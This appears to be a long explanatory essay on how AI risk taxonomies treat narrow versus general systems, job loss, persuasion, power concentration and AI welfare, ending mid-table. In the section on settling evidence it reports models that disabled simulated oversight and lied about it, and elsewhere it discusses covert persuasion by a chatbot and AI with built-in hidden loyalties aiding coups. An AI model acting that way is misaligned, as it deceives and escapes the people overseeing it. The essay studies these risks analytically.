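An obvious objection to this much detail is that nobody can act on it. Combining the repository's causal codes with its subdomains gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 24 = 648 combinations. The list also keeps growing, and the December 2025 revision alone added about 200 risk categories, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). A minister who can fund only three projects needs to know which ones to choose. Stahl concedes that his list of 39 issues needs more work before it can show priorities.

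A long list is more useful for checking than for choosing. Slattery and colleagues suggest that developers go through the 24 subdomains during design reviews. The length helps here, because reviewing an irrelevant item takes a few minutes, while forgetting a relevant one may lead to a lawsuit. Engineers who had thought only about a loan model's accuracy might notice that it could leak applicants' records, or that nobody could explain its decisions.

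Choosing requires judgements about likelihood and severity. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected these from 272 experts in a Delphi study, a survey method that usually runs over several rounds. The experts considered 24 kinds of risk, several of which have nearly the same names as the repository's subdomains. If current trends continued, they gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. They expected practical safeguards to help, but five risks stayed above 10% even then:

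- dangerous capabilities
- weapons and cyberattacks
- environmental harm
- inequality and unemployment
- concentrated power

Asking the right questions about a long list can produce a shortlist. The experts also judged information, finance and national security to be the most vulnerable sectors. They named developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies as most responsible for acting, so the minister would have somewhere to start.

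The percentages themselves are harder to use. The study's examples of catastrophic harm are more than a million deaths or losses of more than $100 billion. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage, so the same label covers a very expensive storm and the end of humanity. The experts also gave every one of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of catastrophe even with safeguards. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 5% chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be:

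1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 71%

The items on a long list of risks are not independent, because one disaster could count as a cyberattack, a governance failure and a dangerous capability at once. Adding up the list therefore counts some disasters several times, and a minister who funded protection against the top three items might be paying for the same protection three times.

The four-way grid doesn't rank risks by likelihood either, but it does account for whether humanity could recover, unlike the repository and this study's definition of catastrophe. A longer list could have two more columns beside each risk, one for whether humanity could recover and one for the range of tasks the system performs. Researchers could then count how often people expect an existential catastrophe from a narrow system. A regulator dealing with the shared loan model would also want a column for how many institutions rely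 on the same system.

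## Whether only general systems can threaten human survival

A system competent in only one area could help to end humanity, but in nearly every published scenario this happens because people misuse it or connect it to something already dangerous. Researchers therefore disagree more about whether a narrow system would be the source of the risk than about whether it could be involved. Some also doubt that generality is the right property to worry about.

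### Turchin and Denkenberger's grid

Public debate about AI had focused mainly on robots taking people's jobs and a paperclip maximiser killing everyone. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger looked for dangers between these two. They arranged their scenarios in a grid whose rows run from narrow AI through "young" AI, which is slightly more capable than people, to "mature" AI, which has taken over the world. The columns show whose actions cause the catastrophe. A scenario's row indicates roughly how much time there is to prepare, and its column suggests whom to watch, such as scientists, governments or the AI itself.

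Narrow AI has two rows, one for the systems of the time and one for "robotic brains", which would come slightly later and have some command of language:

| Cause of the catastrophe | Narrow AI of the time | "Robotic brains" |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | Accident in critical infrastructure | Wrong command to a robot army |
| Human terror | AI in dangerous biotechnology | Swarms of killer drones |
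| People knowingly taking risks | One side gains a decisive strategic advantage | Early use of untested AI |
| The AI's own errors | (empty) | Ransomware that improves itself |
| Many agents interacting | Unemployment | An economy that no longer needs humans |
| AI as a passive tool | Help with other weapons of mass destruction | A super-addictive drug |
| Absence of AI | (empty) | Other catastrophes that AI might have prevented |

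The full grid has three more columns, for AI whose goals conflict with people's, AI with badly specified goals, and AI that serves malicious people. All three are empty in both narrow rows and have entries only in the rows for more powerful systems. The grid was designed to reveal neglected dangers, but it still supports part of the usual pairing of general systems with existential risk.

Turchin and Denkenberger call some risks "orphaned", meaning that writers have mentioned them but current scientific discussion leaves them out. They suggest that some risks are more fashionable than others, and that some are neglected because of conflict between groups of researchers. A terrorist with a narrow biological tool could be overlooked in this way, since the case is too speculative for many people who study present harms and involves too little machine intelligence for many who study superintelligence.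 This kind of risk is no longer left out, as most of the documents behind Slattery and colleagues' repository mention cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm.

The grid's main narrow scenario is a computer virus with enough AI to adapt to many kinds of machine. Turchin and Denkenberger accept that an attack on a single kind of target would not cause extinction. They think many attacks at once, or one virus that could reach almost every computer, might cause a global catastrophe if the makers wanted to do as much damage as possible. If such viruses appeared gradually, antivirus companies could prepare, and people could switch off the most vulnerable machines. Neither this scenario nor Kasirzadeh's includes a reason why the survivors could not rebuild.

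The virus is also hardly narrow, since it can model the outside world and fool people in conversation. Turchin and Denkenberger use "narrow" mainly for AI that does not improve itself, while most writers use it for AI that works in one area. In the usual sense, a robot that can drive, talk and do housework is fairly general, and several of the dangers they list under narrow AI come from systems like today's chatbots.

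The best example for the view that narrow systems can threaten human survival is a system that helps to control nuclear weapons. It could start a war without broad abilities because the weapons supply the destructive power. Computer mistakes have been among the main causes of nuclear near misses, including one in 1983 in which the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov intervened. This shows that a narrow system could set off a disaster on the largest scale, though a faulty alarm with no AI in it could start the same war.

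### Power instead of generality

*Defining dangerous AI* (*AI and Ethics*, 2025) argues that AGI may be the wrong concept for identifying the most dangerous systems. The usual definitions of AGI describe a system's abilities and neglect how other agents affect what it can do and which strategies it adopts. For example, a gifted negotiator alone on a desert island has no influence over anyone.

The article proposes to measure "power-intelligence" instead, which is an agent's capacity to influence a class of similar environments that contain other agents. An AI counts as dangerous if it has high power-intelligence and its relations with other agents might give it an incentive to harm them. For example, an AI that competed with people for electricity might gain from harming them, while one that depended on them to run its power stations would have a reason to keep them alive. If robots replaced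 those workers, the system could become more dangerous without learning anything new, so a list of the tasks it can do would not show the change.

The forum post *Not all capabilities will be created equal* argues that an AI could be an existential risk while falling short of most definitions of AGI, because it can get people to do what it cannot. For example, an AI that cannot physically solve a Rubik's Cube can pay or persuade a person to solve it.

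Power-intelligence still involves breadth, because a system's score depends on how wide the class of environments is. Deep Blue would score highly if the class contained only chess games, but a system would need a wide range of abilities to score well in a class that contained markets, elections and wars. The concept is about agents with incentives, so it does not fit a program that has no goals and merely helps a person do harm.

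### Carlsmith's criteria and the human who does the planning

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith also avoids the term "AGI" in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He is concerned with systems that combine three properties:

- **Advanced capability:** the system outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, engineering or persuasion.
- **Agentic planning:** it makes and carries out plans to reach its goals, using a model of the world.
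- **Strategic awareness:** its model of the world represents fairly accurately what would follow from gaining power over people.

A system could have all three without being the best at everything. But it would have to know a lot about people, institutions and machines to plan how to gain power, so in practice it would probably be quite general.

Carlsmith concentrates on power-seeking systems because they would resist attempts to stop them. Radioactive contamination can spread, but it doesn't try to spread or to avoid the people cleaning it up. He accepts that AI systems that don't seek power may do a lot of harm, but thinks that harm is "more easily limited by the power they already have". This describes a loan model well, since it can do only as much damage as banks allow. It is less reassuring about a system that helps control nuclear weapons, which starts with a great deal of power.

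*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an agent needs intelligence, goals and the means to act on the world, and that developers could reduce most kinds of loss-of-control risk by removing any one of these. Its example of limiting intelligence is narrow AI. Aguirre makes a very similar case for tools that lack autonomy, generality or intelligence.

One reply to Carlsmith is that humans can supply the planning and awareness, so the machine needs neither. For example, humans did the planning for Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. An intelligence agency might similarly have an AI that is far better than any person at hacking and persuasion but has no goals, with staff deciding whom to target and when to hide. If the agency used it to gain irreversible control, the result would be an unrecoverable dystopia in Ord's sense. This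 could happen sooner than a takeover by an independent AI because the AI would need fewer abilities.

A defender of Carlsmith could answer that the agency and its AI together have all three properties. That is true, but the human role changes what people can do about the danger. Police can investigate the staff, and employees can refuse orders or tell journalists, whereas giving a machine safe goals is an unsolved technical problem. Human planners can also direct only a limited number of systems at once.

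The reply shows that an existential catastrophe might not require an AI with its own goals, but not that the AI could be narrow, because the agency's system is good at several very different things. "Tool" and "narrow" are easy to confuse, but a chatbot that only answers questions is a tool without being narrow. Biology has better examples of systems that are both tools and narrow.

### What people must add to a biological model

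Some AI models learn from biological data much as chatbots learn from text. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which one of these models generated a significantly modified virus from scratch, the first time generative AI had produced a genome-scale design. The virus infects bacteria, not humans. Biological models are also useful for developing medicines, which makes it hard to restrict them without slowing legitimate research.

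Many biological AI tools are open to anyone. A survey cited by Bengio and colleagues found that only 3% of 375 such tools had any safeguards. In another study, 23% of the highest-performing tools were judged to have high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source.

A person who wants to do harm with these tools must still obtain equipment and regulated materials, carry out difficult laboratory work, and test the AI-generated designs, which often fail. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) attributes AI's slower progress in biology than in mathematics or physics to this dependence on laboratories. But the article mainly reports that a general model has shown it can do a kind of lab work that might give AI a bigger role in experiments, so AI may eventually do some of the work that now requires people.

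Turchin and Denkenberger classify dangerous biotechnology under human terror, which makes the user the source of the risk. This correctly assigns blame but is less helpful for prevention, because nobody can identify every malicious person in advance, while a developer can restrict a tool before releasing it. Once an open tool has spread, governments have to rely on controlling materials and laboratories.

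Generality also affects how much a tool adds. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI points out that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps. Imagine a harmful project with five steps, in which an unaided person has a one in ten chance at each. A narrow tool makes one step certain, while a general assistant only doubles the chance of success at every step:

| Help | Chance of completing all five steps |
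|---|---|
| None | (1/10)⁵ = 1 in 100,000 |
| Narrow tool | (1/10)⁴ = 1 in 10,000 |
| General assistant | (1/5)⁵ = 1 in 3,125 |

With these invented numbers, a general assistant that helps modestly with every step is more dangerous than a specialised tool that helps perfectly with one. The comparison reverses if one step is impossible without the specialised tool, because the general assistant would then be useless.

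Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a general model, similarly distinguishes known weapons from novel ones. The company judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It does not think the model can replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons, though it is not certain.

In cybersecurity, the case for treating narrow systems as a separate danger has weakened. Turchin and Denkenberger expected sophisticated attacks to come from AI that was superhuman at finding software weaknesses but at little else. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, a general model, meets the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Without its usual safeguards, it scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether models can exploit known software flaws, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The same skill can help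 defenders find and repair those flaws, so here too the harm depends partly on who uses the model.

### General models that do specialists' work

Protein design used to be a clear example of a job for specialised AI, and OpenAI had trained a model specifically for proteins, GPT-4b micro. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models could design protein structures and sequences using reasoning and code.

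The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), describes two rounds of laboratory tests. In the first, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five target proteins. Specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (about 11%) bound to their targets, including at least one for each target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported 19%, but the two figures come from separate experiments.

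In the second round, the models redesigned the sequences of existing antibodies, including small ones called nanobodies. Of 182 new nanobody sequences, 128 (70%) bound to their targets, as did 179 of 272 redesigned antibody fragments (66%). These rates are not comparable with those of the first round, when the models started from scratch. On MotifBench, a computer-based test of protein design, 43.7% of the designs from an unreleased OpenAI model met the requirements, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion.

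The general models had therefore not made the specialised ones obsolete, and the first laboratory round depended on both. But the gap is small enough that the ability to design proteins no longer distinguishes narrow systems from general ones. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that GPT-5.6 Sol, another general model, excelled at both protein-design work and reproducing published biological AI tools. Restricting a narrow tool would achieve little if a general model could rebuild it. Bengio and colleagues note that general models can also operate specialised tools for users who would not know how to use them.

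Companies have begun to restrict what general models will do in particular areas. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 and explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that they were the same underlying model. Anyone could use Fable, but a less capable model would answer queries on some sensitive topics. A small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos, which had fewer safeguards in some areas.

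Anthropic had deliberately made the safeguards cautious, and they sometimes blocked harmless requests. In August it reduced biology blocks by about 85% but still barred dual-use work in areas such as virology and toxicology, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The boundary was hard to place because a filter that covers all of biology hinders ordinary researchers, while a looser one requires the company to judge which parts are dangerous.

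The November versions keep the same arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2. A student and an approved laboratory may therefore get different answers to the same question from the same model.

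"General" can therefore describe either what a model can do or what a given person can get from it. Access matters most for misuse, since a malicious user gains nothing from an ability that safeguards block. The underlying abilities matter more for loss of control, because Fable and Mythos would have the same goals and knowledge if training had gone wrong. Aguirre's proposal to reduce liability for narrow systems would have to specify which sense applies. Otherwise, a company might claim that a very capable model was narrow because of a filter it could quickly remove.

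The distinction between domain-specific and general systems still works for a loan model or a chess program. For systems that combine a general model with specialised tools, a regulator would learn more by asking what the combined system can do, who can use it and what equipment it controls.

### Evidence that would settle the question

Seeking power would distinguish a general system from a dangerous tool, so evidence about general systems would have to show whether they are likely to seek it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides the argument that power-seeking AI threatens humanity into several claims. The first two are that some AI systems will pursue goals consistently over long periods, and that some will know they are AI systems and whether they are still in training. The other claims are that some capable, misaligned systems will seek power, and that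 this will permanently disempower humanity.

Researchers can test parts of this now. Bengio and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment in which models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. Because of that instruction, the result shows what the models could do under pressure, not what they would normally do. Similar behaviour in ordinary use, without such an instruction, would be much stronger evidence. The case for treating general systems as a separate problem would be weaker if more capable models kept their goals limited and accepted correction even when they had no sign of being tested.

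The most useful experiment on narrow systems would compare four groups of people doing harmless laboratory tasks: one with no AI, one with a specialised tool, one with a general model and one with both. This would show whether the specialised tool adds anything the general model cannot provide. Including both beginners and experts would also help with the dispute over which of them AI helps more.

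Existing studies fall well short of this. Bengio and colleagues report that evaluations generally test one tool at a time, so they can miss what happens when an AI agent uses several together. Experiments comparing people with and without AI are rare and expensive, and the law limits what researchers can test or publish. Earlier experiments found little or no benefit from AI, but they were small and quickly became outdated. A more recent experiment found that general models without safeguards helped substantially with stand-in tasks, compared with using only the internet.

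Even a perfect experiment of this kind would measure only how much AI helps someone cause a disaster, not whether humanity could recover from it. Humanity's ability to recover would not depend on the kind of AI involved.

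## Concerns that different classifications place differently

Classifications differ on where to place five concerns: autonomous weapons, job loss, mass persuasion, concentrated power and the welfare of AI systems. Some of the disagreements are about what will happen. Others are about what "existential" means or whose suffering counts, and these could persist even if the classifiers agreed on every forecast.

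In *Towards an unanimous international regulatory body for responsible use of Artificial Intelligence*, Chidambaram (2017) proposes a United Nations body, the UIRB-AI, to regulate all uses of AI. Chidambaram sorts concerns into two classes and calls them equally important. Class 1 covers current AI and its immediate consequences, including algorithmic bias and autonomous weapons. Class 2 covers long-term implications, such as the future of employment and the problem of giving machines human values.

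Turchin and Denkenberger's grid is meant to cover only catastrophes that lead to human extinction or the end of civilisation. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts risks by four causes: malicious use, competitive races, accidents within organisations, and rogue AI.

| Concern | Chidambaram | Turchin and Denkenberger | Hendrycks and colleagues | Main source of disagreement |
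|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Class 1 (present) | Narrow AI; mostly a cause of instability | AI race; a possible route to catastrophe | Forecast: how far a war would escalate |
| Job loss | Class 2 (long-term) | Outside the scope, yet in the grid under narrow AI | AI race | Forecast: how much work AI will take over, and when |
| Mass persuasion | Not listed | Narrow AI; a small chance of ending civilisation | Malicious use | Forecast: how far AI can change beliefs |
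| Concentrated power | Not listed | Narrow AI; worldwide dictatorship | Malicious use; existential if permanent | Definition of "existential" |
| Welfare of AI systems | Not listed | Outside the scope | Appears only as a belief that endangers people | View of who counts |

### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon can identify, target and kill people without human intervention. Prunkl and Whittlestone found that writers usually treat the ethics of such weapons as a near-term issue, as Chidambaram does, but treat the effects of much more advanced AI on international security as a long-term one. A drone that chooses its own targets could be classified as either.

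The near-term questions don't depend on forecasts. For example, if a drone mistakes a farmer for a soldier, somebody has to decide who is responsible and whether a machine should have made the choice.

Classifying these weapons as an existential risk requires predicting what they would lead to. Turchin and Denkenberger think "slaughterbots", the small explosive drones that hunt people in a viral 2017 video, are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe by themselves, though they expect them to make the world less stable. Cheap manufacture and precise targeting could turn swarms of drones into weapons of mass destruction, and countries might race to build them as they did with nuclear weapons. Armies could also use drones anonymously and let somebody else take the blame. Turchin and Denkenberger seem right that drones alone are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, because a drone doesn't reproduce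 as a virus does, so anyone who wanted to kill everybody would have to manufacture an enormous number of them.

Hendrycks and colleagues similarly say that these weapons may be an "on-ramp" to catastrophe, though their existence is not necessarily a catastrophe in itself. They worry that automated forces could turn an accident into a war before people could intervene. The likelihood of this depends mostly on what the weapons are connected to. For example, a border skirmish between drones is dangerous if the countries also have nuclear weapons and very little time to interpret what happened.

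Chidambaram is closer to this position than the table suggests. The paper argues that a country that gave up autonomous weapons would have to resume building them if a rival continued, and gives this as a reason for an international regulator. This is an argument about an arms race, even though the weapons are filed under immediate consequences.

### Job loss

Turchin and Denkenberger call unemployment one of the milder AI risks and exclude it from their discussion, yet their grid has an entry for "AI-driven unemployment". The article's later pages partly explain the entry. Species often die out because competitors take over their place in the environment, and Turchin and Denkenberger think people whose labour had lost its value could become an "endangered species" in about a hundred years. In one version, people live on a basic income, feel useless and turn to addictive drugs that AI has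 designed. The article therefore covers a population decline that starts with job loss, but not job loss itself. The grid would have been clearer if the entry had named the decline.

Chidambaram's label refers to time. Chidambaram's 2017 paper put employment in Class 2, although it also proposed an "AI tax" to compensate for lost jobs and acknowledged that officials would struggle to tell software that replaces a worker from software that helps one.

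Call centres are a good place to look for early effects on employment because chatbots can answer routine questions. In October 2026, the workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported the first sustained fall in call-centre employment since its records began in 2009, in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*. Worldwide headcount was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. It had fallen year over year for eight quarters in a row, most steeply in the latest quarter.

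The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots, but this does not prove that chatbots caused it. A comparison within middle-income countries is more informative. Before ChatGPT's release, call-centre employment there rose in step with other office and administrative work. Afterwards it stalled or fell while other white-collar employment kept growing, so a general slump in office work cannot explain the change. Another change that affected only call centres, such as customers switching to apps, could still explain it.

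The workers are harmed, but usually not ruined. Of those who move to another job, 10.8% go into better-paid work in technical support, customer success, or software and data. Half go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

Other evidence is more encouraging. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), an opinion piece, reports that outsourcing in the Philippines is still expanding and employed about 1.9 million people in 2025. That figure covers call centres, information technology and other business services, so it is compatible with Revelio's. Some poorer countries might also gain from AI, according to Fortune (2026). An early AI feature that translated eBay listings increased international exports by 17.5%, and the economist Emma Harrington suggests that AI may now be making it easier to trade labour across borders in the same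 way. A call centre in Manila could then win work from one in Ohio even if the total amount of work fell.

None of this is close to the nearly complete replacement of workers that Kulveit and colleagues have in mind when they write about people losing control of the economy. At the average pace since the peak, call-centre employment would take more than 30 years to halve. But the decline is accelerating, and the technology is improving much faster than it was in 2023, so that average is probably a poor basis for a forecast.

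Expert forecasts don't settle how to classify job loss either. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, and a 50% chance of AI automating all human occupations by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests that the answers depended heavily on the wording. Someone who believes the earlier date may see job loss as a threat to human control within a generation, while someone who believes the later date can reasonably treat it as a labour policy issue.

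### Mass persuasion

Turchin and Denkenberger see a small chance that election interference could end civilisation by causing civil wars and global instability. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that people's beliefs could depend almost entirely on which AI systems they talk to most. Both concerns require AI to be good at changing minds, and two experiments published in 2026 suggest very different levels of persuasiveness.

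Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a non-political chat, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

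AI had the advantage of writing 294 words per reply in less than a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers restricted AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasiveness well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also bad at noticing when their partner told them something false.

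AI also influenced behaviour. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p, and AI raised it by about 21p.

These effects mostly wore off. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

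The policy conversations had a median length of 14 minutes, and a chatbot in ordinary use would rarely get someone's full attention for that long. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion under conditions closer to everyday use. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 people at least four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic fit naturally into the conversation. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had a single conversation with one that argued openly.

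On a hypothetical vote about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the eight covert weeks shifted opinion by one percentage point and the open conversation shifted it by 21. The one-point result could easily be chance, although a small effect did appear across a broader set of three questions.

The covert chatbot seldom had an opportunity to persuade people about basic income. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everybody's home screen, four in ten people in the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned it. The covert arguments were passing remarks, and Velez and colleagues estimate that their effect on the people who received them was about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People in the covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so a company that tried this might lose customers.

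A determined company could have a larger effect by training a model to persuade instead of just instructing it to, or by continuing the persuasion for years with users who had come to think of the chatbot as a friend. But Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which few Americans have firm opinions, and they expect smaller effects on more divisive issues.

The two studies are compatible, since one measures how persuasive a conversation is and the other also accounts for how often such conversations happen. Together they suggest that mass persuasion is a serious danger to elections but unlikely to be an existential risk by itself. A one-point shift is enough to reverse a 50.5 to 49.5 vote, provided that nearly everyone uses the same chatbot and it pushes them all in the same direction. The wrong result could end civilisation only if it then led to a war or helped somebody take power permanently.

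### Concentrated power

Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe includes a permanent world dictatorship. A writer who uses "existential" only for extinction would exclude it, even if that writer and Ord made identical forecasts.

Turchin and Denkenberger set aside existential risks that damage humanity's potential without ending civilisation, which seems to exclude a global dictatorship. But they include "computer totalitarianism", a world government that relies on mass surveillance, and mention that Bostrom counts a global dictatorship as existential. They add that such a society would be fragile and could collapse completely, which puts it within their scope.

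Hendrycks and colleagues count a permanent dystopia as an existential risk even if society never collapses. They worry that such a regime would be too stable. Totalitarian governments have often fallen at vulnerable moments, such as the death of a dictator. An AI that helped run the state would not die, and it would reduce the number of officials whose cooperation the rulers needed. They also see a danger in some remedies for other AI risks. A government that tried to prevent bioterrorism by restricting powerful AI to a few trusted parties and watching everyone else might create the conditions for such a regime.

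The most detailed account of how a group might take power is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). It describes three ways that AI could help:

- A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him, so nobody is left to refuse an illegal order.
- Executives at an AI company build hidden loyalties into their systems, which then help to design the next generation and eventually end up in the army.
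- A few people keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, hack or develop weapons.

Coup leaders might not need to control the entire army, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough when other forces didn't intervene. The coup scenarios require AI far more capable than anything available in April 2025, and some also require armies and governments to hand over a lot of work to it. The scenarios don't require misalignment, because an AI that did exactly what its owner wanted would be ideal for a coup. Solving the technical problem of control would therefore not remove this danger and could make it worse.

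*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems that help governments become more authoritarian. Recurring features include merged databases, excessive reliance on automation and gaps in oversight. These features appear in democracies as well as autocracies, and they don't necessarily depend on advanced or even accurate AI. For example, a person may lose the freedom to travel because inaccurate software put them on a watchlist and no official will overrule it. Concentrated power therefore belongs in both the domain-specific and general rows of the four-way grid. Whether it belongs in the existential or non-existential column depends on whether people can still undo it.

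Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, turn that last point into a test with three conditions. AI must enable a small group to gain power, the group must use it to severely disempower most people, and the arrangement must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully challenge or reverse it. They note that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026. That share might help someone meet the first condition, but Nvidia has not disempowered most of humanity, and rivals and courts can still challenge it.

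*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why the usual means of correction would fail, because concentration of power alone does not establish it. 80,000 Hours considers extreme concentration of power one of the world's most pressing problems but defines it more strictly than many people might expect. Even a coup in the most powerful country would not qualify by itself, because no single government makes all the important decisions or has more than a quarter of the world's economy.

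These tests are useful because they let us distinguish a monopoly from a catastrophe while still treating the monopoly as a problem. But entrenchment is hard to recognise in advance, and once nobody can reverse the arrangement, it is too late for a regulator to act.

### The welfare of AI systems

The other four concerns are about harm to people. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also ask whether people could wrong a machine. Their answer depends on whether the machine has moral status, which means there are reasons to treat it well for its own sake. A rock has no moral status, a mouse has some because it can feel pain, and a person has more.

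"The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence" discusses two qualities that might give a machine moral status. Sentience is the capacity for experience, such as feeling pain. Sapience is a set of higher abilities that includes self-awareness and responding to reasons. A sentient machine with no language would be more like an animal than a wind-up doll, and hurting it without a strong reason would be wrong. If it also had the sapience of a normal adult, it would have the same moral status as a human being.

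Two principles support this conclusion:

- **Substrate non-discrimination:** two beings that function alike and have identical conscious experiences have equal moral status, whatever each is made of.
- **Ontogeny non-discrimination:** their moral status is also equal however each of them came into existence.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky defend the substrate principle by comparing its rejection to racism. In their view, being made of silicon matters no more in itself than skin colour does. They defend the ontogeny principle by pointing out that people already accept it for humans. A child conceived through IVF has the same status as any other, and even most opponents of human cloning agree that a clone would too. A being's origins can still matter indirectly. If a medical procedure caused a fetus to develop without a brain, the child's status would be different because the mind was missing, not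 because of the procedure itself.

Neither principle implies that a computer can be conscious. A person could accept both and believe that no machine will ever feel anything.

A classification of threats to humanity has no category for the suffering of AI systems. If a company ran a million copies of a system that can suffer, and its customers were delighted with the results, humanity would have nothing to recover from, so neither the existential nor the non-existential column of the four-way grid would apply. The rows, which separate domain-specific from general systems, don't help much either, because a general system could feel nothing and a narrow one could in principle feel pain.

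Turchin and Denkenberger explicitly exclude "mind crime", meaning pain inside a computer simulation. Hendrycks and colleagues' overview covers only the risk to people. They expect people to become attached to chatbots and demand rights or autonomy for them, and they list this among the reasons somebody might release a dangerous AI. This describes the whole problem if the systems feel nothing, but if they can suffer, some of those demands might also be justified.

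The main counter-view is that no present system has interests, so the missing category is empty. Bostrom and Yudkowsky reported wide agreement on this when they wrote their chapter. On this view, people could copy, change or delete programs without wronging the programs, and any duty not to do so was owed to someone else, such as the owner.

That agreement was about programs like Deep Blue, so it doesn't settle the question for models that hold conversations about their own feelings. Such conversations are weak evidence of sentience, though, because the models learned from text in which humans describe their feelings. The sceptics may well be right about today's systems. But the grid already includes a takeover by an AGI, which has not happened, so a lack of actual cases is not a good reason to leave a category out. A better reason is that a list of risks to humanity doesn't need to include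 dangers to anything else, but AI ethics is a broader subject than risks to humanity.

Who counts can also change what qualifies as extinction. In one of Turchin and Denkenberger's scenarios, everyone has uploaded their mind to a computer. The uploads behave normally and the world looks cheerful, but the uploads have no experiences. Turchin and Denkenberger think this is unlikely. If the uploads did have experiences, the same event would be closer to a migration than an extinction.

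Hendrycks and colleagues report that Google co-founder Larry Page regards AIs as humanity's rightful heirs and has called it "speciesist" for humans to keep control of them. Someone who shares that view might not consider it a catastrophe if AI replaced humans, though most people presumably would.

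## Whether warnings of extinction reduce public concern about present harms

The public version of the distraction hypothesis predicts that warnings of extinction draw people's worry away from present harms such as bias and lost privacy. Experiments on 10,800 people found no consistent effect, although one experiment came very close to finding one. There is much less evidence on whether the warnings distract newsrooms and donors, whom critics complain about at least as much as they do about ordinary readers.

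### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), and registered their hypotheses in advance. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one.

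Hoes and Gilardi showed one group of participants five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group saw five about immediate risks, a third saw five about benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers started with real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups.

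Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The three main measures were:

- **Capability:** how likely it is that AI will cause the problem or be capable of causing it
- **Likelihood:** how likely the outcome is within ten years
- **Impact:** how significant the outcome would be if it happened

Study 1 used only the capability question. Hoes and Gilardi realised that people might be mixing likelihood and impact in their answers, so they asked about the two separately in Study 2 and used all three measures in Study 3.

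The table shows how many points the existential headlines added to the average rating. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and testing that many will produce some low p-values by chance. The adjusted p-values account for this.

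| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | p | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | < 0.01 | < 0.01 |
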